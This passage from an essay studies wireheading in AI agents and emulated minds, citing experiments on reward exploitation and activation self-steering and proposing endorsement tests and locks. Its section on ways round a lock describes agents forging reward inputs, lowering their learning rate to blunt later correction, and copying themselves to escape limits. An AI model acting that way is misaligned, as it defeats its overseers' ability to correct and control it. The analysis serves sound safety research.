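Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the false view. That is fair, but the models did not exploit it very well. An agent that fully used the bucket could have observed a reward of about 55, while one that honestly watered the tomatoes could have earned about 15. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was 13.3, so it probably used the bucket occasionally without settling there. Since nobody had told the models to water tomatoes, they may not have known that the bucket gave them a false view.

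In another world, a flask of whisky gives the agent a small reward and then makes most of its later moves random. All four models scored close to the maximum, so they nearly always reached the gold, whatever they did about the whisky. This is mild evidence that a capable model won't impair itself for a small reward, but it is little evidence about what a model would do for a large one.

A model can also score well by accident. In a third test environment, an agent is scored on not avoiding a tile that may switch it off. One of the Qwen models scored very well because it mistook the tile for something to collect and walked into it. After the interruption, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

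The experiment closest to Ruth's situation gave a model control over a pattern in its own internal activity. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes text. To find the pattern, they recorded the model's activity as it read short passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted its average activity on passages about states such as distress and dread. Adding the pattern made the model write more cheerfully, and subtracting it made the writing gloomy.

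Berg and Kaiser told one model, OLMo-2-32B, that it was in a "technical configuration session". After two ordinary turns, they applied an "adjustment" for two turns without saying what it did, so the model could only observe its own writing. They then removed the adjustment and gave the model two tools, one to apply it again and one to clear it. The model had eight opportunities to use them. The adjustment was off at the first opportunity and on from the second onwards unless the model used a tool to change it. They ran 200 conversations in each condition and used random patterns of the same strength as a comparison.

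The model cleared negative patterns on about 35% of turns at full strength and about 21% at half strength. It cleared positive patterns on 4 to 5% of turns and random ones on about 7%, so it was not just removing anything unfamiliar. In one transcript, it denied having personal experiences in the same turn that it called the tool to clear a negative pattern.

The model was much less likely to give itself the positive pattern. After exposure at full strength, it did so at the first opportunity in 13.5% of conversations. That is more than the 6.5% for random patterns, but not reliably more than the 10% in conversations where it had received no adjustment. Self-administration stayed rare in later rounds. Berg and Kaiser also mention an experiment by Sid Black and Joseph Bloom in which two Qwen3 models did not ordinarily steer themselves during tasks, but sometimes did so after a simulated user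 had repeatedly rejected their work.

This is some evidence against the idea that a capable system will seek any positive state it can reach. If Ruth were like OLMo, she would turn the control up from 10 and leave it alone at 55. The positive pattern did influence models in a separate experiment, in which they wrote about two places with meaningless names while Berg and Kaiser steered them during the passages about one of the two. With the steering off, five of seven models leaned towards a place linked with the positive pattern and away from one linked with the negative pattern, even when the visible text was identical and only the model's stored internal activity differed. The effect was nearly absent in a version of OLMo that had only learned to predict text. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage of training in which a model learns to favour one answer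 in a pair over the other.

The pattern may still be nothing like a mood. When the passages described visits by somebody called Maya instead of by the model itself, steering them shifted the model's own choice by about the same amount. It also changed the model's prediction of what a third person, who had visited neither place, would choose. So the pattern seems to work mainly by marking the place as good, not as a memory of having felt good there. Berg and Kaiser say their results do not establish that the models experience anything. The grades and resets in the other experiments do not establish this either, because none of them needed a feeling to work.

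OLMo may also have cleared the negative pattern in response to the gloomy text it had just written, treating it as a sign of a malfunction. The tool experiment does not separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden pattern, and Berg and Kaiser ran it on only one model.

The result provides the least evidence about what would happen after a first press. OLMo's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed throughout the conversation. The model could use the record of its earlier tool use, but no learning process strengthened its tendency to use the same tool again. According to Byrnes, that strengthening is what makes the first press dangerous. Ruth would keep learning after she tried the control, as the rats did.

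## What natural selection does to minds that reward themselves

Humans keep learning from reward all their lives, as the rats did, and most never collapse into self-stimulation. One explanation is that they have never had the means, because any ancestor that could trigger its own pleasure at will died without offspring. If so, human history is poor evidence about Ruth, who has a control her ancestors lacked. But selection might also keep digital minds as a group from collapsing, since a mind that only enjoys itself will probably leave fewer copies than one that works.

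### Why people cannot switch pleasure on

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky argued that if we could "deliberately seize control of our pleasure systems", we could have the pleasure of success without achieving anything, and "that would be the end of everything". He cited no experiment, but reasoned that pleasure helps people learn by imposing checks on them, such as the boredom that sets in when a pleasant activity is repeated. He thought every learning machine needed some protection of this kind, because otherwise it could get stuck repeating one activity endlessly.

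Nearly twenty years later, Minsky gave an explanation in terms of survival. *From Pain to Suffering* (Minsky, 2005), a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, ends with a section called *Emotional Exploitation*. In it, he describes starting to fall asleep over a technical theory. He imagined that a rival, Professor Challenger, was about to develop the same technique, and a moment of anger kept him awake. Challenger was actually a close friend in a different field, though the two had recently argued.

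Minsky asks why a mind has to trick itself into staying awake instead of turning sleep off, and answers that "Directness would be too dangerous". People who could turn off hunger would risk starving, and people who could turn off sleep would probably wear out their bodies. If they could turn on anger, they might spend most of their time fighting. Few animals with such powers would live to have descendants, so brains evolved ways to keep minds from meddling with the systems that keep them alive.

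This passage is about hunger, anger and sleep, but the argument also applies to pleasure. Earlier in the chapter, Minsky notes that pleasure makes it hard to think about anything else and makes a person want it to continue. An animal that could bring on pleasure whenever it liked might ignore hunger or an approaching predator.

Davies's blog post *Controlling Pleasure* applies the argument to pleasure directly. A person rakes a lawn, sees that she has finished, and feels pleased. Both the seeing and the feeling happen in her brain, yet she can't skip the raking and go straight to the pleasure. Davies thinks people who could will themselves to feel pleasure probably wouldn't do much else, and that those who had to work for it were more likely to reproduce.

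Neither Minsky nor Davies shows that any animal ever had such control over its pleasure system and died out because of it. Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* that the parts of the mind that make plans and use language can't understand the signals inside the parts that do the detailed work, which is why people can't explain how they balance on a bicycle. Perhaps the planning parts never had a usable connection to the pleasure system for selection to remove.

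If animals with direct access to their reward systems kept dying out, minds like ours tend to collapse when they get it, but if no animal ever had that access, evolution provides no evidence about what such minds would do. Tomasik asks whether selection is the only reason we don't see widespread wireheading, or whether wireheading would be rare even among newly created agents, and says he has no confident answer.

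### Restraint that nobody has tested

On either explanation, nobody has tested human restraint in people who can edit their own reward systems. Most people go back to work after a pleasant weekend, but they could not have made that pleasure last all year. Ruth inherits their habits of moderation without the limits that helped produce them, unless somebody builds new limits into her software.

Drugs and electrodes give people partial control over their reward systems. The results range from Adam, who adjusted his own stimulation carefully, to the woman who spent her days turning the dial on her thalamic stimulator. But drugs wear off and damage the body, and electrodes require a surgeon. Davies suggests meditation as another source of partial control. Some traditions claim that long practice brings joy, and he wonders whether meditators have rewired their brains to get a little more control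 over pleasure. If they have, it is mildly reassuring that many of them lead orderly lives. However, a pleasure that takes years of practice is mostly available to patient people, while Ruth's control would work the first time for anyone.

Davies also imagines a button on a person's chest that produces an enormous surge of pleasure. He expects most people to want it at first and then have second thoughts, and says he would refuse it because it doesn't fit his values. Like the survey answers about the experience machine, these are predictions by someone who hasn't had the experience.

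Ruth could still get bored, and Tomasik, like Minsky, considers boredom an important protection. Without boredom or something like it, a simple learner may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. Tomasik adds that each extra unit of a resource, such as a tenth apple right after nine others, does less for an animal's survival, so it should also bring less reward.

Whether boredom would protect Ruth depends on where the control acts. If it added 45 points to her mood before her brain adjusted for boredom, the adjustment could gradually bring her back down. If it set the final result to 100, she could be completely used to the feeling and still be at 100. An engineer might not know which of these a control did until somebody had used it for a while.

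Minsky thought that the brain also protects a person's idea of what she ought to be like. She can reverse an ordinary change of mind if it turns out badly, but if she changes her ideals, she may have no reason left to change them back. Ruth's ideals would be patterns in memory too, so a program with enough access could change them as well as her mood.

### From one mind to a population

Tomasik expects many minds to refuse wireheading if they judge it by the values they hold beforehand, but his argument about populations doesn't depend on this. Reward signals motivate animals to do things that help them survive and reproduce. An animal that can fake the signals will concentrate on faking them. Drug addicts who care more about their next dose than about food or sex are less likely to pass on their genes. Tomasik argues that if a drug is common enough for long enough, selection will favour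 organisms that don't find it very rewarding.

Many people of East Asian descent carry a gene variant that makes drinking unpleasant by causing flushing and nausea. Carriers become dependent on alcohol less often than other people. Drinking may have led natural selection to favor the variant, but geneticists disagree about whether it did. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, wrongly lists people of East Asian origin among those whom alcohol harmed most because they lacked adapted enzymes.

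In a population of emulations, the saved state from which a company makes copies would serve the same function as genes. If copies of Ruth kept dropping out to sit at 100 while copies of her colleague Tom kept auditing, the company would soon run more copies of Tom. This could happen far faster than human evolution because the company would not have to wait for children to grow up.

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that natural selection would probably overcome wireheading eventually. They point out that most people have no interest in trying opiates, despite knowing about them and being able to get them. They also suggest that some minds might come to rely less on reward and more on rules such as "do what you ought". But they ask whether humanity would have enough time to adapt. In the meantime, neglect, overdoses and low fertility could weaken a civilisation. They consider extinction from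 wireheading alone very unlikely, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing it at once, but they think it could contribute to a collapse that also had other causes.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that societies have survived earlier addictions because these either spread slowly enough for people to respond or affected only a small part of the population. Drug overdoses killed about 72,000 Americans in 2017, around 2.6% of all deaths, which was a disaster for the people involved, but the country could carry on. They think a new kind of stimulation would be more dangerous if it spread as information, seemed harmless at first, and gave its users a reason to share it.

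A mood control could have all of these features. Ruth could send a friend the instructions in a short message, her first day at 100 would feel wonderful, and out of kindness she might want others to feel the same. The habit would then spread by persuasion, which could be much quicker than the company's switch from Ruths to Toms. Turchin and Denkenberger also write that emulations would be likely to slip into wireheading, but the only reason they give is that emulations would have greater access to their own reward function, which doesn't show that they would use this opportunity to wirehead.

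### How many dropouts a population can survive

A small model shows when copying can make up for these losses. All its numbers are illustrative. Let *A*ₜ be the number of active minds at the start of year *t*. During the year a share *d* of them drop out for good, and the rest then grow by a share *g* through copying, so

*A*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₜ(1 − *d*)(1 + *g*).

If a fifth drop out each year and the rest grow by half, the active population changes by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. It grows by 20% a year, and 1,000 active minds become about 6,190 after ten years. The population holds steady when (1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) = 1, which gives

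*d* = *g*/(1 + *g*) = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3.

If the remaining minds increase by 50% a year, the population shrinks only if more than a third drop out each year. If they doubled every year, the population could lose up to half its members annually without shrinking. A human population whose remaining members increased by 1% a year would start to shrink once about 1% dropped out annually. Low fertility is therefore a more serious worry for biological humans than for minds that can be copied quickly.

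Every mind in this model has the same chance of dropping out, so the model shows growth exceeding losses but no selection. To add selection, suppose 990 of the 1,000 minds have a 40% chance of dropping out each year, while the other ten have a 5% chance and pass their resistance on to their copies. The susceptible group then shrinks by 10% a year (0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9), and the resistant group grows by 42.5% (0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425).

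| Start of year | Susceptible minds | Resistant minds | Total active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 722 | 29 | 751 |
| 7 | 474 | 119 | 593 |
| 10 | 345 | 345 | 690 |
| 13 | 252 | 999 | 1,251 |

Tomasik is right about this population, and so are Turchin and Denkenberger. Selection lets it recover, but only after it has lost about 40% of its active members, and it takes more than twelve years to return to its original size. A civilisation might not last that long. If the first minds to drop out included the few who knew how to run the power supply, the resistant minds could be lost too.

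The rescue also depends on the population starting with ten resistant minds. Turchin and Denkenberger are reassured that human brains vary and that some are less prone to addiction than others. But if all 1,000 minds were copies of Ruth from the same saved state, they might all be equally susceptible. The population would then shrink by 10% every year, and selection would have no better mind to favour. The company could restart from a copy of Ruth saved before she found the control, but that copy might find it too.

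### What selection leaves unprotected

A population can grow even as most of its original members drop out. In the first version of the model, each mind has an 80% chance of getting through a year without dropping out, so its chance of getting through ten years is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The active population grows sixfold over the same decade, but this doesn't improve the odds for any of the first 1,000 minds.

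Selection limits the share of wireheads only among active minds. In the same example, about 5,190 minds would have dropped out to become wireheads by the end of the decade. If trust funds paid for their hardware, or the law forbade anyone to delete them, they would make up about 46% of all existing minds, even while counts of companies and finished audits showed a booming economy.

Selection would favour wireheading if somebody deliberately copied the inactive minds. A wealthy hedonist might decide the best use of a data centre was to fill it with copies of Ruth at 100. These copies would multiply as long as he kept paying for them, however little they did for themselves.

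Selection also doesn't penalise self-stimulation that leaves a mind's work unaffected. A copy of Ruth that kept its setting at 100 and still audited well would earn enough to keep running, and would get copied. A collapsed copy that worked only to protect its setting might get copied too.

Selection can also remove things that people value. Tomasik reports a friend's observation that society is already drifting towards wireheading, through junk food, video games and sex with birth control. These satisfy people's desires without making them more likely to survive or gain power, so a competing species without such tastes would have an advantage. The same reasoning applies to many of Ruth's attachments. The company might choose to copy a version of her that never phoned her lonely friend and spent the evening on another audit instead.

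## Testing whether a mind endorses an edit to its own rewards

Natural selection might keep a population of digital minds working, but it wouldn't protect a particular mind that stopped working, or a friendship that gave no competitive advantage. A more direct safeguard would be a reflective endorsement test, which checks each edit before it takes effect. If Ruth asked to move her mood from 55 to 70, her operators would first find out whether she approved of the change while she was well informed and undisturbed. Wanting the edit would not be enough to pass, because people can want something badly and disapprove of wanting it. The woman with the thalamic electrode, for example, begged others to limit her access to the stimulator and soon demanded it back.

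### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, explained such conflicts by separating two levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

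Frankfurt imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it with everything he can think of, but fails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. He may plan cleverly to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by the desire for it.

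An endorsement test checks for a second-order volition. Ruth would probably enjoy 70 more than 55, but her operators need to know whether she wants to live by the desires she would have at 70. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not about editing minds, and his account allows two kinds of bad approval. He notes that a person may form second-order volitions on a whim, without thinking seriously about what is at stake. He also doesn't require them to arise in any particular way. Addicting a man doesn't normally make him glad to be an addict, but an edit to software could produce both the craving and the gladness.

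### Conditions for a fair answer

To rule out approval on a whim, the operators would have to decide what Ruth must know, what mood she must be in, and how long her approval must last.

Ruth should know what the edit changes and how other minds behaved after making it. If she falsely believed that she would carry on working at 100, she could accept an edit she would otherwise refuse. But facts can also sway people without giving them reasons. Some theories define a person's good by her informed desires, and Loeb (1995) criticises them for taking a causal approach to the question. A film of blissful copies of Ruth might make her want the edit, and a film of her friend alone in his flat might make her refuse it, even if she already knew everything in both.

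Requiring her to be calm would exclude requests made just after a quarrel or during an hour at 100. The philosopher Connie Rosati suggests "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. That is sensible for most decisions, but a depressed mind might stay distressed for years, so the rule could exclude the mind that most needed help.

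A waiting period can greatly reduce the chance that a mind makes an edit it rarely endorses. Suppose Ruth would approve a bad edit on one day in 100. If she could make the edit at any time, she would almost certainly do so within a year. If she had to approve it on three days, each a week apart, each application would have a one-in-a-million chance (0.01³) of succeeding. Even with daily applications for a year, the total chance would be below 0.04%. An edit that she favoured on 95% of days would still pass at the first attempt 86% of the time. These figures assume that the days are independent, but a low mood that lasted a month could cover all three, so the waiting period has to be longer than her bad spells usually are.

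### Approval after the edit

Letting Ruth try the new setting and then asking whether she endorses it is an unreliable test, because an edit that makes her contented with everything will also make her contented with the edit. With her setting at 100, she could be like the willing addict, ready to restore it if it fell.

Suppose that half of all proposed edits are harmful. Suppose also that minds approve afterwards of 99% of the good edits and 95% of the harmful ones, because nearly all of the edits make them happy. When a mind approves, the chance that its edit was harmful falls from 50% to

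0.95/(0.95 + 0.99) ≈ 49%.

When a mind objects, the chance rises to

0.05/(0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%.

The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds generally. We would learn almost nothing from Ruth's approval at 100, but a complaint from her at 100 would be a good reason to undo the edit. The German patient who found 5 volts too strong gave this kind of warning. So it is worth asking minds about an edit afterward as well as beforehand, as long as the later answers can only count against it.

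### Approval before the edit

Ruth at 55 has not yet been influenced by the edit, but she may not understand what she is judging. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it and it changes what she cares about. Her best-known everyday example is having a first child. A woman can learn beforehand how tired new parents are, but not what it will be like to love her child, and the preferences she bases her decision on may change after the birth. A permanent mood of 100 could be transformative in the same way.

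David Sobel relied on a similar idea in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He held that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one such life can leave them unable to experience another without bias. If he is right, a trial wouldn't solve Ruth's problem. She would learn what 100 is like, but on Byrnes's account of learning, the trial would also be a first press and could change the values she would judge with.

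Ruth could instead have a copy of herself live at 100 for a month and keep a diary. Reading the diary would be much safer than pressing the control. It couldn't convey the feeling, and the copy's approval would prove little because the copy would already be content. But Ruth could check whether the copy finished its audits and called her friend, which may be what she most needs to know about many edits.

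Requiring approval beforehand can also block edits that a mind badly needs. Suppose Ruth has been at 10 for a year. She no longer wants to see her friend, but she wishes she did. A test that protected her present first-order desires would count a return to 55 as interference, as might a strict rule of goal preservation. A test of her second-order desires, based on Frankfurt's distinction, would allow the return because she wants to want her friend's company again. That test fails if the depression has changed those desires too, and she believes she deserves to feel this way.

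| Edit | Ruth's answer before | Ruth's answer after |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 55, when she wishes to recover | Yes | Yes |
| From 10 to 55, when she thinks she deserves to suffer | No | Yes |
| From 55 to 100 | No | Yes |

A rule that uses only these two answers treats the relief she refused and the jump to 100 the same way. It blocks both if she has to approve beforehand and allows both if her approval afterwards is enough. Her reasons might distinguish them. After recovering, she could point out that at 10 she was wrongly sure her friend was tired of her, and he can confirm that he never was. At 100 she might only be able to add that it feels wonderful, which she had already expected.

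### Gandhi's pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then the offer changes to $1 million for a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would hardly behave any differently, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts.

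Alexander supposes that every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% more murderous than he already is. The original Gandhi therefore plans to stop after five pills. But the decision about the sixth falls to a man with 95% of his pacifism, who cares a little less about it and would be comfortable at 90%. That man takes five more pills, and so do his successors, until Gandhi is rampaging through the streets of Delhi. He approved of each pill before he took it, but the original Gandhi would have been appalled by the result.

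Mood edits could work the same way. Suppose that each one-point rise in Ruth's resting mood removes 2% of her original concern for her friend, and that she will always accept an edit that removes up to 5% of it. She would refuse a single jump from 55 to 100, which would remove 90%. Yet she would approve each of 45 one-point steps and end up at 100 with the same 90% gone.

The obvious remedy is to judge every step by the values Ruth started with, and to count the total change. The first step leaves her with 98% of her original concern and the second with 96%. The third would leave her with 94%, and the starting Ruth would not accept a total loss of 6%, so she stops at 57. The remedy still allows her to become much happier if the steps change her concern less. If each point reduced it by only 0.1%, all 45 steps would reduce it by 4.5%, and the starting Ruth would not object on her friend's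 account.

Somebody has to keep the starting values available, which is easier for software than for people. The operators could save a copy of Ruth before her first edit and consult it about every later edit. However, Bostrom warns that uploading might corrupt an emulation's goals, so even the earliest copy might not quite share the human Ruth's values. A copy saved after a software fault had held her at 100 could differ from them much more.

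Ruth may also ask to update the standard. At 57 she may find the saved copy rather stern and think her present self would be a fairer judge. If the operators replaced the copy every year, she could lose 5% of her remaining concern each time, leaving about 36% (0.95²⁰) after 20 years. If they never replaced it, she would spend centuries being judged by a version of herself that had learned nothing since it was saved. Judging by starting values prevents slow corruption, but it can also prevent slow improvement, since a bigot who lost his prejudices one at a time might have horrified his former self.

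Alexander's own remedy is for Gandhi to choose a limit in advance and bind himself to it. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. This is cruder than consulting a saved copy, because Gandhi has to pick the number before he knows how the pills will affect him, but it is also harder to argue with. Alexander applies the idea to computer games, where he always wants ten more minutes, at midnight and again at 12:10. Midnight works as a limit because it stands out, and if he ignores it, he won't believe in any other stopping point. Ruth could slide from an hour at 100 into a month in the same way without asking for a new edit, so a test would have to cover how long a setting lasts as well as how high it is.

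### An ideal adviser

Every actual version of Ruth is a flawed judge, since the earlier ones know too little and the later ones may owe their opinions to the edit. Some philosophers consult an imaginary version instead. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, quotes Peter Railton's proposal that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasoned without error. The imaginary person has to say what the real one should want, not what he wants for himself, because their needs differ. Someone who knows everything wouldn't want to look up when a film starts, but can see that an ordinary filmgoer should.

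Sobel and Rosati doubt that there could be such an adviser. Sobel argued that to know every life open to Ruth, she would have to live them one after another, forget each before the next began, and recover all the memories at the end. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer crazy88 and a co-author set out Sobel's objections to this process in an essay. Suddenly remembering a life may be very different from having lived it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. She might also decide, after the best of these lives, that the real Ruth would be better off dead, because a life at 55 could seem unbearable to someone who remembered one at 100.

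*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) gives a version of the objection in which an adviser who could fully appreciate two very different lives would have no settled personality from which to prefer one. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains that a person has the same tastes whether she picks licorice or peach ice cream, but in choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of determined obtuseness she is choosing which sensibilities to have. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only how hard such an adviser is to imagine, and that her argument doesn't affect theories that ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This weaker standard is enough for an endorsement test.

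Rosati also asks why a real person should care what her adviser wants. A man with no empathy may be unmoved to hear that an empathetic version of himself would stop pointing out his friends' faults. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers a related argument of Rosati's by treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. This fits Frankfurt's picture well. If the man wishes he were kinder, his adviser's opinion bears on something he already cares about.

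Shemmer imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The adviser now wants the real person to convert too, though the real person can see no reason to. Shemmer proposes that advice should count only if the person, or somebody she reasonably trusts, could in principle see why it is justified. This is the most useful idea in the debate for a mind considering a mood edit. It would let the recovered Ruth overrule her refusal at 10, because her friend can vouch for her reasons. It would give little weight to a Ruth at 100 who could only report that she was glad.

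Sobel's remaining objection is that a person changes over time, so she has many possible advisers who may disagree. crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating versions of a person that developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade like a parliament. They admit that a parliament chosen at random could be full of mad members if most paths led to madness. In Ruth's case, most paths might lead to 100, which would give the wireheads a majority. The simulated members might also be minds that deserve decent treatment.

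Their more general reply is better. A definition of what is good for a person has to give the right answer in every case, but a method for finding out what is good for them only has to be accurate enough to use. Sobel and Rosati give strong reasons to doubt that an ideal adviser could define what is good for Ruth. But they don't rule out that Ruth would judge an edit better when she is calm and informed, with a saved copy and a frank friend, than she would on a bad evening.

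### Which edits would pass

A test with these features should stop edits made on impulse, and edits that a mind wants only because it is wrong about facts somebody could have told it. It should also stop a series of small steps whose combined effect the original mind would reject, provided the operators measure the right effects. If they tracked Ruth's audits but not her phone calls, she could pass every check while losing interest in her friend.

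This test can't stop changes that nobody submits for approval. A software fault could hold Ruth at 100 without her approval, and ordinary learning could gradually change what she wanted. Some minds may also have no second-order volitions. An agent that only maximises reward, however intelligent, resembles Frankfurt's wanton. If its operators asked whether it approved of an edit, it would give whichever answer it expected to bring more reward.

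The test also can't stop a mind that knowingly prefers self-stimulation. About half of the people in one survey said they would take a pill that made nearly all of life pleasant, and some of them would presumably still want it after a year of calm reflection. If Ruth cared mostly about her mood, knew that she would neglect her friend and her work at 100, and still asked for it every month for a year, she would pass the test and collapse into self-stimulation as a willing addict.

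## Locking and limiting access to reward machinery

If an endorsement test fails, engineers could still lock part of the reward machinery so that the mind can't change it alone or can't change it quickly. A lock works whether or not the mind approves of an edit. But a crude lock would block edits by a mind that needs help as firmly as edits by one about to collapse into self-stimulation.

Suppose Ruth's resting mood has sunk to 30 over a bad year. She wants to get back to her old level of 55 without losing interest in her audits or her lonely friend. A good lock would allow this without letting her end up at 100. It would also have to deal with three risks. The first trial might teach her to want another, she might use the control more often or turn it higher, and months of small changes might alter what she cares about.

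### Six ways to limit a mood control

The simplest design is write protection, in which the operating system blocks any instruction from Ruth's program to change the memory that sets her mood. Human brains have something similar, since people can't decide to feel pleased. Ruth can't try changing her mood even once, so she has nothing to escalate, but ordinary learning can still slowly change what she wants. Write protection also leaves her mood at 30 unless somebody else can change the setting. The other designs all need some write protection, because Ruth could remove any limit she could edit.

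A ceiling lets her raise her mood up to a maximum. It makes the first trial less rewarding and stops her from going higher, though not from going back more often. A fixed maximum of 60 would also limit upward drift, but one set at "ten points above your present resting level" would rise with that level. The ceiling should apply to her resting level, not her moment-to-moment mood. Otherwise a good audit could do little to lift her mood, and work might lose some of the appeal she wanted to keep.

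A fading signal gives Ruth less with each use and recovers when she leaves it alone. If the first press of the day lifts her mood by 10 points and each later press adds half as much as the one before, she can't gain more than 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points that day. This discourages rapid escalation, but her first try would still come at full strength, and she could get into the habit of pressing it every morning. Fading would work better for a bad evening than for a bad year, because her mood would keep sinking back to 30. The control's recovery could depend on something else, such as a visit to her friend, as with the cycle in *Wireheading Done Right*, though she might then start visiting him to restore the control.

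A charge takes away something she cares about with each use, such as money, running time or some of the reward itself. It can deter even a first trial if she knows about it beforehand. But a charge per press hardly matters if she can press once and stay at 100, so her operators should charge for each day she spends above 55, which would leave her recovery free. Drift weakens any charge, because if Ruth came to care less about money, losing it would deter her less. The charge also has to be built into something she can't replace. Everitt and colleagues point out that once an agent is running a new reward function, the old one can't penalize it for the switch.

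The learning rule from the discussion of first presses shows how some of these limits might work. As before, Ruth values work at 1 and the untried control at 0.5. An unlimited press brings a reward of 10, and each press moves the value she places on the control 30% of the way toward the reward she got. The table shows that value after a number of presses.

| Limit | 1 press | 2 presses | 5 presses | 10 presses |
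|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.35 | 5.35 | 8.40 | 9.73 |
| Ceiling that cuts the reward to 2 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Each press brings half as much as the last | 3.35 | 3.85 | 2.14 | 0.42 |
| Price of 5 per press | 1.85 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 4.87 |
| Price of 9.5 per press | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control is more rewarding than work whenever the figure is above 1. This ceiling delays that by only one press. To prevent it, the ceiling would have to make the control no more rewarding than work. With fading, the control is more rewarding than work from the first press until the eighth. A penalty for using the control has to remove nearly all of its benefit.

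With a one-week delay, Ruth asks on Monday and her mood rises the following Monday. If she asks in distress after a quarrel, she has time to withdraw the request. The delay should also make the first trial safer, because the rise comes while she is doing something else and her brain is less likely to link it to asking. A delay alone does little to prevent escalation, since she could send a request every day and, after the first week, get a rise every day. The operators would have to allow only one request at a time and limit its size. At five points a week, she would be back at 55 in five weeks, but she would reach 100 nine weeks later, so she would also need a ceiling.

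Finally, somebody else could hold a key, so that Ruth's mood changes only if they both agree. The keyholder hasn't felt what the control does, so her first trial doesn't alter his judgement. He can refuse when she begs for more, and the woman with the thalamic electrode needed someone to do that. He may also notice slow drift if he remembers that Ruth used to ring her friend every Sunday, but people get used to gradual change, so he would do better to keep notes.

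A combination of measures would probably suit Ruth best. Her operators could write-protect the machinery, let her resting level rise by up to five points a week, cap it at 60, and ask a keyholder of her choice to check each month that she still works and sees her friend. The weekly limit must not be too tight. Some Parkinson's patients stayed unwell because their clinics let them make only very small changes.

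### Ways round a lock

Barring a mind from its reward signal doesn't stop it from wanting more reward. If Ruth can't edit the rule that turns events into mood, she can still change the events it detects. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. They also mention virtual reality, which people use partly to fool their own reward systems. Ruth's office is already virtual, so she could easily forge grateful letters from clients.

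If Ruth has to read the forgeries herself, they have a drawback for her, because she no longer knows which clients are satisfied. Everitt and colleagues note that this drawback disappears if the agent and its reward function have different inputs, since the agent can then deceive the function while still seeing the world accurately. So engineers who isolate the reward machinery by giving it separate sensors may make forgery more attractive.

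Ruth could also edit her memories or beliefs. If a quarrel has taken 15 points off her mood, deleting her memory of it could restore them as well as moving the control would. This might be worse than the edit the lock prevents, because if she had only raised her mood, she would still know about the quarrel and could apologise. Engineers can't lock her beliefs completely, because she has to change them to learn anything.

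An agent can also get around a lock on its reward system by changing how it learns. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent able to edit how it learns, or which edits it accepts, can keep performing well for now while making later correction less effective. Suppose the operators let Ruth adjust her own learning rate because it isn't part of her mood. At a rate of 0.3, ten disappointing experiences with the control would close 97% of the gap between what she expected and what she got. At 0.001 they would close 1%, and she would still want to use the control almost as much as before.

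A mind could also build a successor without the lock. Ruth could copy herself onto a rented computer and start the copy at 100. The original Ruth would feel no better, so how tempting this is depends on whether she thinks of the copy as herself. She could also pay somebody to break the lock. Tyler raises this objection to designing a mind that feels revulsion at the thought of modifying its goals, because such a mind would have a reason to hire a third party to do it.

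Tyler thinks that walling off a superintelligence's utility function is bound to fail, and Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working forever as agents become more capable. This is a good argument about minds far cleverer than the people who build their locks, but it is much weaker for Ruth, who thinks like an ordinary accountant. Banks keep accountants out of their vaults, and a careful engineer could probably keep Ruth out of her own settings for a long time.

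### Mistakes and keyholders

A perfect lock would also preserve any mistake in the settings it protects. If engineers scanned Ruth during the worst month of her life and write-protected her resting level at 30, she could spend centuries there. Someone has to be able to correct such a mistake, so in practice every design needs a keyholder, even if ordinary use requires no one's consent.

The keyholder has power over Ruth. A Nautilus article discusses whether doctors or patients should set the level of euphoria in brain stimulation. The German patient's neurologist refused to make him a little happier, but the patient could at least go home and stay away. Ruth can't leave if the company that runs her also holds her key. The company could lower her mood whenever she missed a deadline, or keep her so contented that she never asked for a day off. A kinder keyholder could also have a conflict of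 interest. Her lonely friend might refuse to raise her mood because he feared she would stop ringing him.

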